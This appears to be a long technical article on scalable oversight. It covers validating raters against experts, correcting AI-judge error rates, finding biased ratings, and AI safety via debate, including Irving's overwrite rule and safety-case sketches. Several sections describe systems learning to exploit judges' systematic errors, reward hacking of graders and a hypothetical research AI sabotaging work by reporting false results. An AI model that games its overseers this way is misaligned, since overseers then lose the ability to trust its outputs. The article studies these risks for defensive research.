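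In some environments, a small error in the inferred reward can also cause a large change in behaviour, so Hong and colleagues measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards rather than the quality of the resulting behaviour. A developer cannot calculate their bound from people's choices alone, because the divergence in it depends on how people behave given the true reward, which is unknown. A rater model that predicts new ratings well may still be wrong about the raters' errors, because models that disagree about which parts of the ratings reflect values and which reflect errors can make identical predictions. To choose between such models, the developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as expert verdicts on a sample of cases.

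## Checking raters against experts and expert reference models

An expert reference, such as the physicians' verdicts in the medical chatbot example, can show where raters go wrong. Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers sometimes use an expert reference model instead, a model trained or prompted to give the verdict an expert would. The term has no settled use. Some researchers call such a model the expert, and the "gold" reward model in the overoptimisation experiments played a similar role.

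### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design called sandwiching, which follows a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the system by questioning or training it, without help from the experts or their writings. The experts score the result only when the participants believe they have succeeded.

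The experts have to stay out until then because the design imitates a future in which no expert can check the system. If the training used expert labels, a success would show only that expert labels work. Researchers hope that a method that succeeds at the first attempt on many such tasks will also succeed where nobody knows the answer, but this is an extrapolation.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so an answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, whose questions are about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and gave people five minutes per question. The participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but could not retrain it. Four people per task answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

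| Who answered | MMLU, % right | QuALITY, % right |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The AI system alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the AI system | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the AI system, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The assistant's help closed 55% of the gap between one person and the experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. It also made people overconfident, which nobody would have noticed without an answer key. When the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

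The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. The researchers also dropped the best of the five original participants in each group, who had outperformed the AI system without its help. The 90% for experts on MMLU is what the makers of the test assumed a committee of experts would score, not a measured result.

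### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who already relies on raters can use expert verdicts to estimate how many of a system's outputs are really right. Suppose that raters accept 80% of the outputs. Experts check a sample and find that the raters accept 95% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, so the false-positive rate is 40%. If $\theta$ is the share of all outputs that are right, then

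$$0.80=0.95\,\theta+0.40\,(1-\theta),\qquad \theta=\frac{0.80-0.40}{0.95-0.40}\approx 0.73$$

In general, with an acceptance rate $a$, a share $t$ of right outputs accepted and a false-positive rate $f$,

$$\theta=\frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, the correction requires raters to do better than chance, meaning $t$ must exceed $f$. Its denominator is the $J$ that Gupta and Joshi use for faulty verifiers. When $J$ is small, the correction magnifies any mistake in the measured rates.

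Now suppose that training raises the false-positive rate to 60% while the raters still accept 80% of outputs and 95% of the right ones. The share of right outputs is then

$$\theta=\frac{0.80-0.60}{0.95-0.60}\approx 0.57$$

A developer who kept using the old false-positive rate of 40% would still report that 73% of outputs were right. Using the old rate can also show an improvement when there was none. If 73% of outputs were still right after training, the higher false-positive rate would raise acceptance to about 85%, and a developer correcting with the old rate would calculate that 83% were right.

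The false-positive rate rose by a similar amount in the disputed experiments by Wen and colleagues, so developers need to repeat the expert check on the system's current outputs after training changes them.

### What happens when developers reuse old error rates

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works with the old rates when the new system is right more or less often than the old one, provided that a rater's verdict depends only on whether an output is right. Training breaks that condition when it makes wrong outputs more persuasive or otherwise takes the system outside the reference distribution.

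Reusing an AI judge's error rates across models can make a comparison much less accurate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points, respectively. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

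The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them. Their $J$ values were 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. A method that used separate checks for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times its true lead.

Reuse is tempting because fresh expert checks are expensive, and the correction needs many of them. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

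$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2\,t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that raters judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the expert-checked sample. An alternative that Fiedler tested, PPI++, starts from the share of right outputs in the expert-checked sample. It then adjusts that share according to whether raters were more or less generous on the sample than on all the outputs:

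$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(a_{\text{all}}-a_{\text{sample}})$$

When the raters are little better than chance, the weight $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate relies on the experts alone. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the worked example, with 10,000 ratings and 200 fresh expert verdicts. For the error-rate correction, half of the 200 outputs are right and half are wrong.

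| Method | Raters accept 40% of wrong outputs | Raters accept 60% of wrong outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert verdicts only | ±6.2 points | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±7.5 points | ±13.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±6.2 points |

With raters this unreliable, a developer who has 200 fresh expert verdicts would do better to ignore the 10,000 ratings than to use them in the simple correction. With more accurate raters, the correction would be the better choice. It also lets a developer apply the same error rates to the next system without consulting experts again, but Fiedler's results show that this is dangerous. PPI++ makes some use of the ratings, but most of its precision comes from the expert verdicts.

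Researchers sometimes have to apply error rates to kinds of data on which they weren't measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. In a checked sample, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviewers, although the sample contained none of those. They call the assumption that the rates also hold for human pairs plausible but untested.

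The correction also fails when a checker reports no problems. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, an AI judge flagged no failures in one batch. The paper argues that a rate of zero puts no limit on the true failure rate without independent human data. That is too strong if the judge's sensitivity is known, because a judge that caught a random 20% of failures would probably flag at least one of 1,000 outputs if more than about 1.5% were failures. But the 20% in this study refers to patterns of failure, not single failures, and a pattern the judge never recognises can be common and still produce no flags.

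### Finding biased ratings with a small trusted set

An error rate doesn't tell a developer which ratings to distrust. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, look for the ratings that pull a reward model away from a small set of trusted comparisons, which experts could supply. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. For a comparison $d$, its influence on the trusted set is

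$$I(d)=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the reward model's loss on that comparison, and $L_{\text{trusted}}$ is its total loss on the trusted set. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how each loss changes with the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts the comparison's gradient into a change in the parameters. A positive $I(d)$ means that giving this comparison more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels. The exact calculation takes too much computation for a language model, so the researchers approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

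They first added errors to 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF by reversing 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In another version, they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers. In pairs of one reversed and one untouched label, the influence score ranked the reversed label as more harmful about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other scoring methods did so about 60% of the time.

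The researchers then applied the length test to the original, unaltered labels. Human annotators reviewed the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores and 100 chosen at random.

| Comparisons reviewed | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 most harmful by influence score | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method more than triples the number of errors that a reviewer finds in 100 comparisons. It is less suited to automatic correction, because reversing all 100 flagged labels would have corrected 47 but made 38 correct labels wrong.

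As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect planted biases, but they had to resemble the training data. When the trusted set came from another dataset, the success rate for detecting length bias fell from 80% to 62%. The developer also needs to suspect a particular bias in advance. The researchers found length bias by building a trusted set in which the better answers were short. A set that shared the raters' preference for long answers would have made the biased ratings look helpful.

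Min and colleagues also tested whether influence scores could teach a simulated non-expert to rate like a simulated expert. The two raters perceived correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity identically and differed only in how much weight they gave each. The researchers used 432 of the expert's comparisons to adjust the non-expert's weights. Agreement between the two rose by 15.8%, while the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Changing the weights would not help a real rater who cares about correctness but cannot see that an answer is wrong.

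### Training with scarce expert judgment

For tasks such as writing a story or planning research, experts may be able to judge individual outputs but not the hundreds of thousands that training produces. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to train models using only a small number of expert judgments. A weaker model graded most outputs during training. At intervals, an expert judged new outputs and explained its verdicts, and the researchers used these explanations to update the weaker grader before training continued.

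The expert reference models were Claude Opus 4.1, which judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5, which judged research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. In each case the weaker grader came from the same model as the system being trained. To find the best achievable result, the researchers also trained each system directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. The table shows how much of that improvement each of the other methods recovered and how many fewer expert judgments it needed.

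| How the weaker grader learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Through its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Through retraining on the expert's explanations | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Better instructions helped the story grader but not the research-plan grader. Retraining worked for both, but a story grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without the explanations, was much easier to exploit. After every update, the system's true score began to fall within 200 training steps.

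These results also support repeating the check, because agreement between the weaker grader and the expert fell as training went on, and fell faster for graders that were easier to exploit. Measuring that agreement cleanly took about 1,000 expert judgments. When the grader learned through its instructions, most of the expert judgments went into detecting overoptimisation and choosing between possible graders.

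In the tests of instructions, Ye and Benton selected outputs for the expert to judge at random, by the grader's uncertainty, or by its disagreement with the expert, and all three methods worked about equally well. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, by contrast, reported gains from selecting cases in conflict. Ye and Benton's graders could use only five to ten full examples at a time, which may explain why the selection method made little difference.

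When Opus 4.1, the expert model, graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4–5 points out of 100. More importantly, it supplied both the training signal and the final score. If Opus 4.1 systematically favors a certain kind of story, a system that recovered 100% of the improvement has learned that preference too. Long training on the expert's scores also made the systems' outputs collapse into a few repeated forms, and the researchers stopped the training by hand. A grader that reads one story at a time may be unable to detect this repetition.

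### Answers with known flaws

Checking raters against experts is more informative when the experts record what is wrong with an answer, not just that it is wrong. Otherwise a rater who rejects a faulty proof because it is badly written gets the same credit as one who finds the faulty step. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long answers in which experts confirmed the reasoning or identified its errors. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The usable material includes 222 medical answers, 382 science answers, 1,266 items about programs and 2,282 separately labelled sentences about surgery.

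The researchers asked language models from 2024 and 2025 to decide whether each answer was correct and, if not, to identify the error. For some datasets, human experts did the same tasks. The researchers used a Claude model to check whether each identified error matched the one on record.

| Material | Verdict: best model | Verdict: experts | Error found: best model | Error found: experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
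| Medical answers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether programs work | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about programs with a right verdict but a wrong reason | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

The verdict score (F1) combines the share of correct answers that the checker accepted with the share of accepted answers that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. Accepting every medical answer would have scored 0.44, so the clinician's 0.55 was a modest improvement. That 0.55 comes from one clinician, whereas the record drew on several. A panel might have done better. On surgery, a majority of three clinicians scored 0.94, though the task was different.

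The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason. Experts failed to name the recorded error in 74% of them. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the task may be ambiguous, since skilled programmers can describe a bad argument's faults in different ways. If so, part of that failure rate reflects disagreement between experts rather than mistakes.

Developers could mix answers with recorded flaws into their raters' ordinary work to measure false-positive rates. These rates would be most reliable for flaws similar to the recorded ones. In several datasets, experts or models inserted the flaws deliberately, and Recchia and colleagues warn that systems trained to persuade may make different mistakes.

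### Errors in the experts' answers

Experts also write wrong answers and faulty tests. FrontierMath scores AI systems against reference answers to very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026, its maintainer, the research institute Epoch AI, released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. SWE-bench Verified uses software tests to check whether an AI system has fixed a fault in a program. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark. But the audited problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems had such tests.

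Errors in the reference matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose the reference is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent of the system's. If the system is wrong on 20% of the questions, the reference is wrong in about 17% of their disagreements, but if the system is wrong on only 2%, that share rises to about 72%. A developer who treats every disagreement as the system's mistake would then mostly penalize correct answers.

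Random errors in the reference make raters look worse than they are, while errors it shares with the raters make them look better, because it approves some of the same wrong outputs. In the first worked example, 73% of outputs were right and raters accepted 40% of the wrong ones. An imperfect reference would change the developer's measurements as follows.

| Expert reference | Measured false-positive rate | Estimated share of right outputs |
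|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 40% | 73% |
| Wrong at random on 5% of outputs | 47% | 70% |
| Accepts half of the wrong outputs that raters accept | 25% | 78% |
| Accepts all of the wrong outputs that raters accept | 0% | 84% |

In the last case, the raters appear to never accept a wrong output, and the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the raw acceptance rate of 80%.

### Errors that models share

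An expert reference model is especially likely to share errors with the system it checks. Developers may have trained both on the same web text and on ratings from similar people. The two can also start from the same model, as Ye and Benton's weaker graders and systems did. The reference model then tends to mark the system's mistakes as correct for the same reasons the system made them.

Fiedler's biology test shows that using models from different companies does not remove the problem. Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 4 31B both ranked the better model well below the worse one. A developer who used one judge to check the other would have seen them agree on the wrong ranking. Both judges also favoured Qwen on mathematics, by 4.6 and 3.8 points, although the two models being judged were almost equally accurate. This evidence comes from two judges and two subjects, so it does not show how common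 shared errors are.

Models and people can also miss the same errors. Recchia and colleagues examined the arguments with right verdicts but wrong reasons and found that both models and annotators often overlooked subtle errors. An expert reference model trained on those annotators' verdicts would learn to overlook the errors too, and would add prediction errors of its own.

Human experts still need to check the reference model. They should rate outputs from the current system before seeing the model's ratings, and developers should keep some of the experts' ratings out of all training. Once a system has been trained against a reference model, a high score from that model may mean only that the system has learned to produce what the model rewards.

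## Debate when the judge makes systematic errors

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to oversee AI systems whose work no person could check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each attacks the other's arguments, and a judge decides who has won. In training, the winner earns the reward, so the judge's verdict is the oversight signal.

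### The case for debate

The argument for debate has three premises:

1. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's argument.
2. A debate can reduce a large disagreement to small questions that the judge can settle.
3. A true answer is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for flaws.

Suppose one AI system, Alice, claims that a large program never leaks passwords. Alice splits the claim into ten smaller claims that together imply it, one for each part of the program. A second system, Bob, picks the one that looks false, and Alice splits that one into ten more. After five rounds they reach a claim about a few lines of code, which a person can read. The full argument contains 100,000 claims of that size, but the person has to judge only one.

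If the program leaks passwords, then each time Alice splits a false claim, at least one of the smaller claims must also be false. Bob can keep choosing a false one until the person sees an error in a few lines of code. If the program is safe, every smaller claim is true, and Alice wins whichever one Bob picks.

The 2018 paper also has a mathematical version of this argument. With perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that this result requires Bob to work out which of Alice's smaller claims are false.

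### The premise that fails

Debate assumes that the judge can settle the small questions, and systematic errors undermine that assumption. If people reliably overlook a certain kind of flaw, Alice can defend a false claim by building her argument so that its only flaws are of that kind. Even if Bob points the judge to the exact lines that leak the passwords, the judge approves them and Alice wins.

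True claims are even more vulnerable, because Bob needs only one small claim that the person will wrongly reject. If people wrongly reject 1% of true small claims, the full argument contains about 1,000 such claims. Even an argument with 100 small claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one, if the errors are independent.

In debate, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Their human judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used rhetoric designed to exploit biases. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined a model judge's mistakes on a logic task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and found that the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

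A debater trained on the verdicts of a judge who makes systematic errors can gain more by learning what the judge gets wrong than by being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider this the default outcome with current models and procedures unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Systematic errors complicate this because a judge can be well above the minimum on most questions but below it on a few.

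### Letting the challenger overwrite answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a change to the rules of debate that would stop Alice from winning by relying on a small number of human errors. Irving wrote the paper for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

Irving starts from the full procedure that a debate shortens. For the password claim, people would judge all 100,000 small claims, and the procedure would combine their verdicts. A debate is meant to reach the same result with much less human work, which is useful only if that result is right. Random errors are manageable because several people can judge the same claim. If people are systematically wrong about some of the small claims, the procedure would have to use different questions that avoid those errors, and he thinks this is a lot to demand.

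He therefore assumes that there are not too many errors, although nobody knows where they are. Let $x$ be a small question, $H(x)$ the human answer and $\mu$ a distribution of questions, which states how common each one is. The assumption is

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big]\le\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon=1\%$, people are wrong on at most one in 100 questions drawn from $\mu$. Irving hopes other methods can handle errors whose location is known.

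Bob then gets a new power. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions $R$ and may replace the human answer to any of them with any other answer. The only restriction is that the set must be small:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[x\in R\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Letting one side, Bob, falsify answers can protect a debate from human error. People get at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions wrong, so Bob could choose exactly those questions and put in the right answers. If Alice can win whatever Bob does, she can also win in that case, which means that the claim would have convinced a judge who never made a mistake. The developers don't need to know which answers were wrong. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument robust to errors on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions.

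The drawback is that Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so many true claims will lose. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, which lets Bob overwrite 100 answers. If Alice's argument needs 20 answers to all be right, Bob can defeat it by overwriting one. Alice would need at least 101 such arguments, with no question in common, for one to survive. An argument from broad evidence is much harder to defeat. If a conclusion needs a majority of 1,000 answers and 900 support it, Bob can reduce the support only to 800, and Alice still wins.

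Long chains of reasoning are therefore fragile under this rule. The password claim, for example, fails if even one of its 100,000 parts is false. If Alice loses, that also doesn't show the claim was false, so developers would have to treat the question as unanswered.

### A frozen copy of the challenger

Bob has to commit to the set in advance, since otherwise Bob could simply overwrite whichever answer turned out to decide the debate. But the set has to specify yes or no for every possible question, and a list of that size is far too long to write down. Irving replaces the list with a frozen copy of Bob, which he calls Cliff:

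1. The debaters receive the main question.
2. The developers save a copy of Bob as it is at that moment. This copy is Cliff.
3. Whenever a small question comes up, they ask Cliff whether Bob may overwrite the answer. They reset Cliff to its saved state each time, so one reply cannot influence the next.
4. They draw sample questions from $\mu$ and check that Cliff says yes to no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of them.
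5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question for which Cliff says yes.

Both debaters know what Cliff will do, so an overwritten answer won't surprise either of them. The sampling check takes little human effort because Cliff, not a person, answers the questions. In a sample of 10,000 questions, Cliff would mark about 100, give or take 20, at a marking rate of 1%, and about 200 at a rate of 2%.

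A practical difficulty, according to Irving, is that Cliff needs to have thought through a great deal before the debate begins, including small questions that might come up anywhere in the argument. Irving considers building Cliff gradually during the debate, but different parts of an argument can lead to the same question, so the developers could not simply divide Bob's allowance among the parts.

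The result about robust arguments also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters could choose only sets that they can describe efficiently. Irving suspects that something meaningful would still hold, though he isn't confident. The limit may matter less for errors with a simple pattern, such as trusting confident wording, than for scattered errors with nothing in common. A trained debater is also most likely to exploit the simple patterns.

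### Ordinary questions and debate questions

Irving identifies the choice of $\mu$ as the weak point. It could describe the questions that people normally receive, or the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can always observe the debaters' questions by running the debaters, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. People may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, while the debaters concentrate on strange ones that mostly fall within that 1%. In the terms used earlier, the ordinary questions are the reference distribution, and applying their error rate to a debate is extrapolation.

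Irving gives no formula for how bad this can get, but one follows from the definitions. Let $\nu(x)$ be how often question $x$ comes up in debates, and let $w$ be the largest factor by which debates over-represent any question, so that $\nu(x)\le w\,\mu(x)$ for every $x$. If $E$ is the set of questions that people get wrong, then

$$\sum_{x\in E}\nu(x)\;\le\;w\sum_{x\in E}\mu(x)\;\le\;w\,\varepsilon$$

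The error rate on debate questions is therefore at most $w$ times the error rate on ordinary ones. If the error rate on ordinary questions is $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $w=50$, the bound is 50%.

A debater can come close to this bound using only ordinary questions. Suppose it draws $n$ of them at random and asks the judge the one most likely to mislead. No question then becomes more than $n$ times as common as before, so $w$ is at most $n$. If the debater can recognise every human error, the judge goes wrong whenever at least one of the $n$ questions is misleading, which has probability $1-0.99^n$.

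| Questions the debater chooses from | Bound on the judge's error rate | Error rate if the debater recognises every human error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |

Fifty questions is a small number to choose from for a system that can generate thousands. The bound is also hard to use, because $w$ is infinite if debates include even one question that never comes up in ordinary work.

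Irving's rule has this problem whichever distribution the developers choose. If Bob's allowance is a share of debate questions, it has to be as large as the judge's error rate on those questions, which could be 50% when $w$ is 50. If it is a share of ordinary questions, 1% is enough to keep the guarantee, but that 1% may include half the questions in the debate. In both cases, Alice may need an argument that still holds when Bob overwrites half the answers, and few true claims have such an argument.

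### Objections to the proposal

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the post, asked how anyone would choose a value for $\varepsilon$. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be verifiable by experiment, but many of the questions people would be asked in a debate have no known answers to compare theirs with.

One of Irving's two suggestions is to get a rough idea of $\varepsilon$ by comparing ordinary answers with those from teams with more expertise and time, which can be more accurate in some cases. This requires knowing $\mu$, which he concedes is hard. The amount of checking would be manageable, because if experts found no errors in 300 random answers, the developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. But this measures disagreement with the experts, so it would miss errors that the experts also make.

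Irving's other suggestion is that developers raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. He said that this option "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as possible while keeping the debates useful, but it offers no evidence that people's true error rate is below the chosen value, which the guarantee requires.

Wei Dai's other objection is harder to answer. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program will eventually stop, with the human replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a given program stops. If $\mu$ treats all programs as equally common, the questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers to all of them. Alice then wins only if she can prove the claim without the oracle's help.

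He was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply dealt only with how to set $\varepsilon$. But most oversight questions are about particular things, such as whether one program leaks passwords. If $\mu$ covers every question people are ever asked, all the questions about one program would easily fit within 1% of it. Narrowing $\mu$ to questions about that program would limit Bob, but the developers would then need to know people's error rate on those questions, which might be much higher than usual.

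Wei Dai assumed that Bob chooses what to overwrite after seeing the main question, and the order of steps in Irving's procedure suggests that this is correct. If Bob had to choose earlier, he couldn't target the answers relevant to one claim. But the guarantee would also be weaker, because it depends on Bob being free to choose whatever overwrites would defeat the claim in dispute. If he had to prepare one set of overwrites for all claims, he might leave in place the errors that a particular false claim relies on.

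Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that the theory needs a more realistic account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can make their mistakes predictable. In Irving's model, the chance of each answer depends only on the question. The model can allow for manipulation by treating everything the judge has just read as part of the question. But questions that follow two pages of skilled persuasion are rare in ordinary work, so including the persuasion in the question makes $w$ larger.

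AISI treats these as research problems in psychology as well as mathematics. Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda covers how to design evaluations that reduce systematic human error, and lists possible causes, including limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, names biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The others are conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise needed to verify answers.

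### Flaws that the debaters cannot find

Debate can also fail even with a perfect judge, if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a quick test that shows it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice splits the range of possible factors in half, claims that neither half contains a factor, and asks Bob which claim is false. Bob can only guess, and as the splitting continues, he would have to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row to reach the smaller factor. The judge could run the quick test too in this example, but a real dispute may have no such test.

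*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the task of the second debater. The first debater, the prover, splits the claim into parts. The second, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and does not have to identify the false one. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, if the conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities.

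The new procedure helps when the debaters cannot find a flaw, but not when a debater finds one and the judge misses it. The debate still relies on human answers to small questions. If people systematically approve one kind of faulty code, an estimator rewarded for predicting their answers will give such code a high probability of being sound, just as the best predictor of ratings reproduces the raters' systematic errors.

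*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes another way to avoid the problem, using a procedure in which Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong. Bob only needs to know how the argument fits together, in order to pick the parts that most affect the outcome. The paper proves that such debates are efficient exactly when fractional block sensitivity is low. Roughly, this is the number of separate groups of small answers that could each overturn the conclusion if they changed.

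That quantity is related to Irving's rule. If a conclusion survives any change to 1% of its answers, every group of answers that could overturn it must contain more than 1% of them, so fewer than 100 non-overlapping groups can exist. Arguments that are robust to human error therefore also take relatively few resources to debate. This doesn't help with fragile arguments, and it assumes that all answers count equally toward the 1%.

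### What a developer would have to show

Developers who wanted to rely on debate would need a safety case, which is an explicit argument that the resulting system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one at AISI for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The case has four main claims: the system has become good at debate, a system that is good at debate is mostly honest, it will stay honest after deployment, and its work can tolerate some errors.

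If the judge makes systematic errors, a system can become excellent at debate by learning to exploit them rather than by being honest. The sketch's last claim offers limited protection, because a research programme may survive occasional mistakes but not mistakes that consistently favour the same wrong conclusion. Irving says the sketch and a research agenda from Anthropic both identify systematic human error as a weak point.

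*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that safety research includes many tasks without clear standards, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Even AI systems with no intention of sabotage could then produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because optimisation concentrates their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. This is the same shift from ordinary questions to debate questions that weakens Irving's assumption about $\varepsilon$.

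Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the way AI researchers use safety cases more generally. Researchers have tended to write a safety case after development to justify deployment, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For debate, the engineers' practice would mean looking for the judge's systematic errors before training begins and again as the debaters improve.

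### Judge hacking and diverse juries

Developers can also use a jury instead of a single judge. In a 2026 paper on recursive debate, in which debaters repeatedly split claims into smaller ones, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call exploiting a judge's biases "judge hacking". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury whose members have different biases could reduce this risk.

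To see the possible benefit in Irving's terms, suppose three judges decide by majority, each is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and debates over-represent some questions by a factor of up to 50.

| How the judges' errors overlap | Majority wrong on ordinary questions | Bound for debate questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three err on the same questions | 1% | 50% |
| They share half of their errors, and the rest are independent | 0.51% | 25% |
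| All their errors are independent | 0.03% | 1.5% |

If jurors' errors are independent, $\varepsilon$ is so small that even strong steering by the debaters does limited damage, but a jury whose members all think alike gives no protection. Voudouris and colleagues predict that this also holds for larger juries.

Judges' errors often overlap heavily, at least among AI models. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a standard formula for the variance of the share of wrong votes on a panel of $K$ judges. If each is wrong with probability $q$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the variance is

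$$\frac{q(1-q)}{K}\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big]$$

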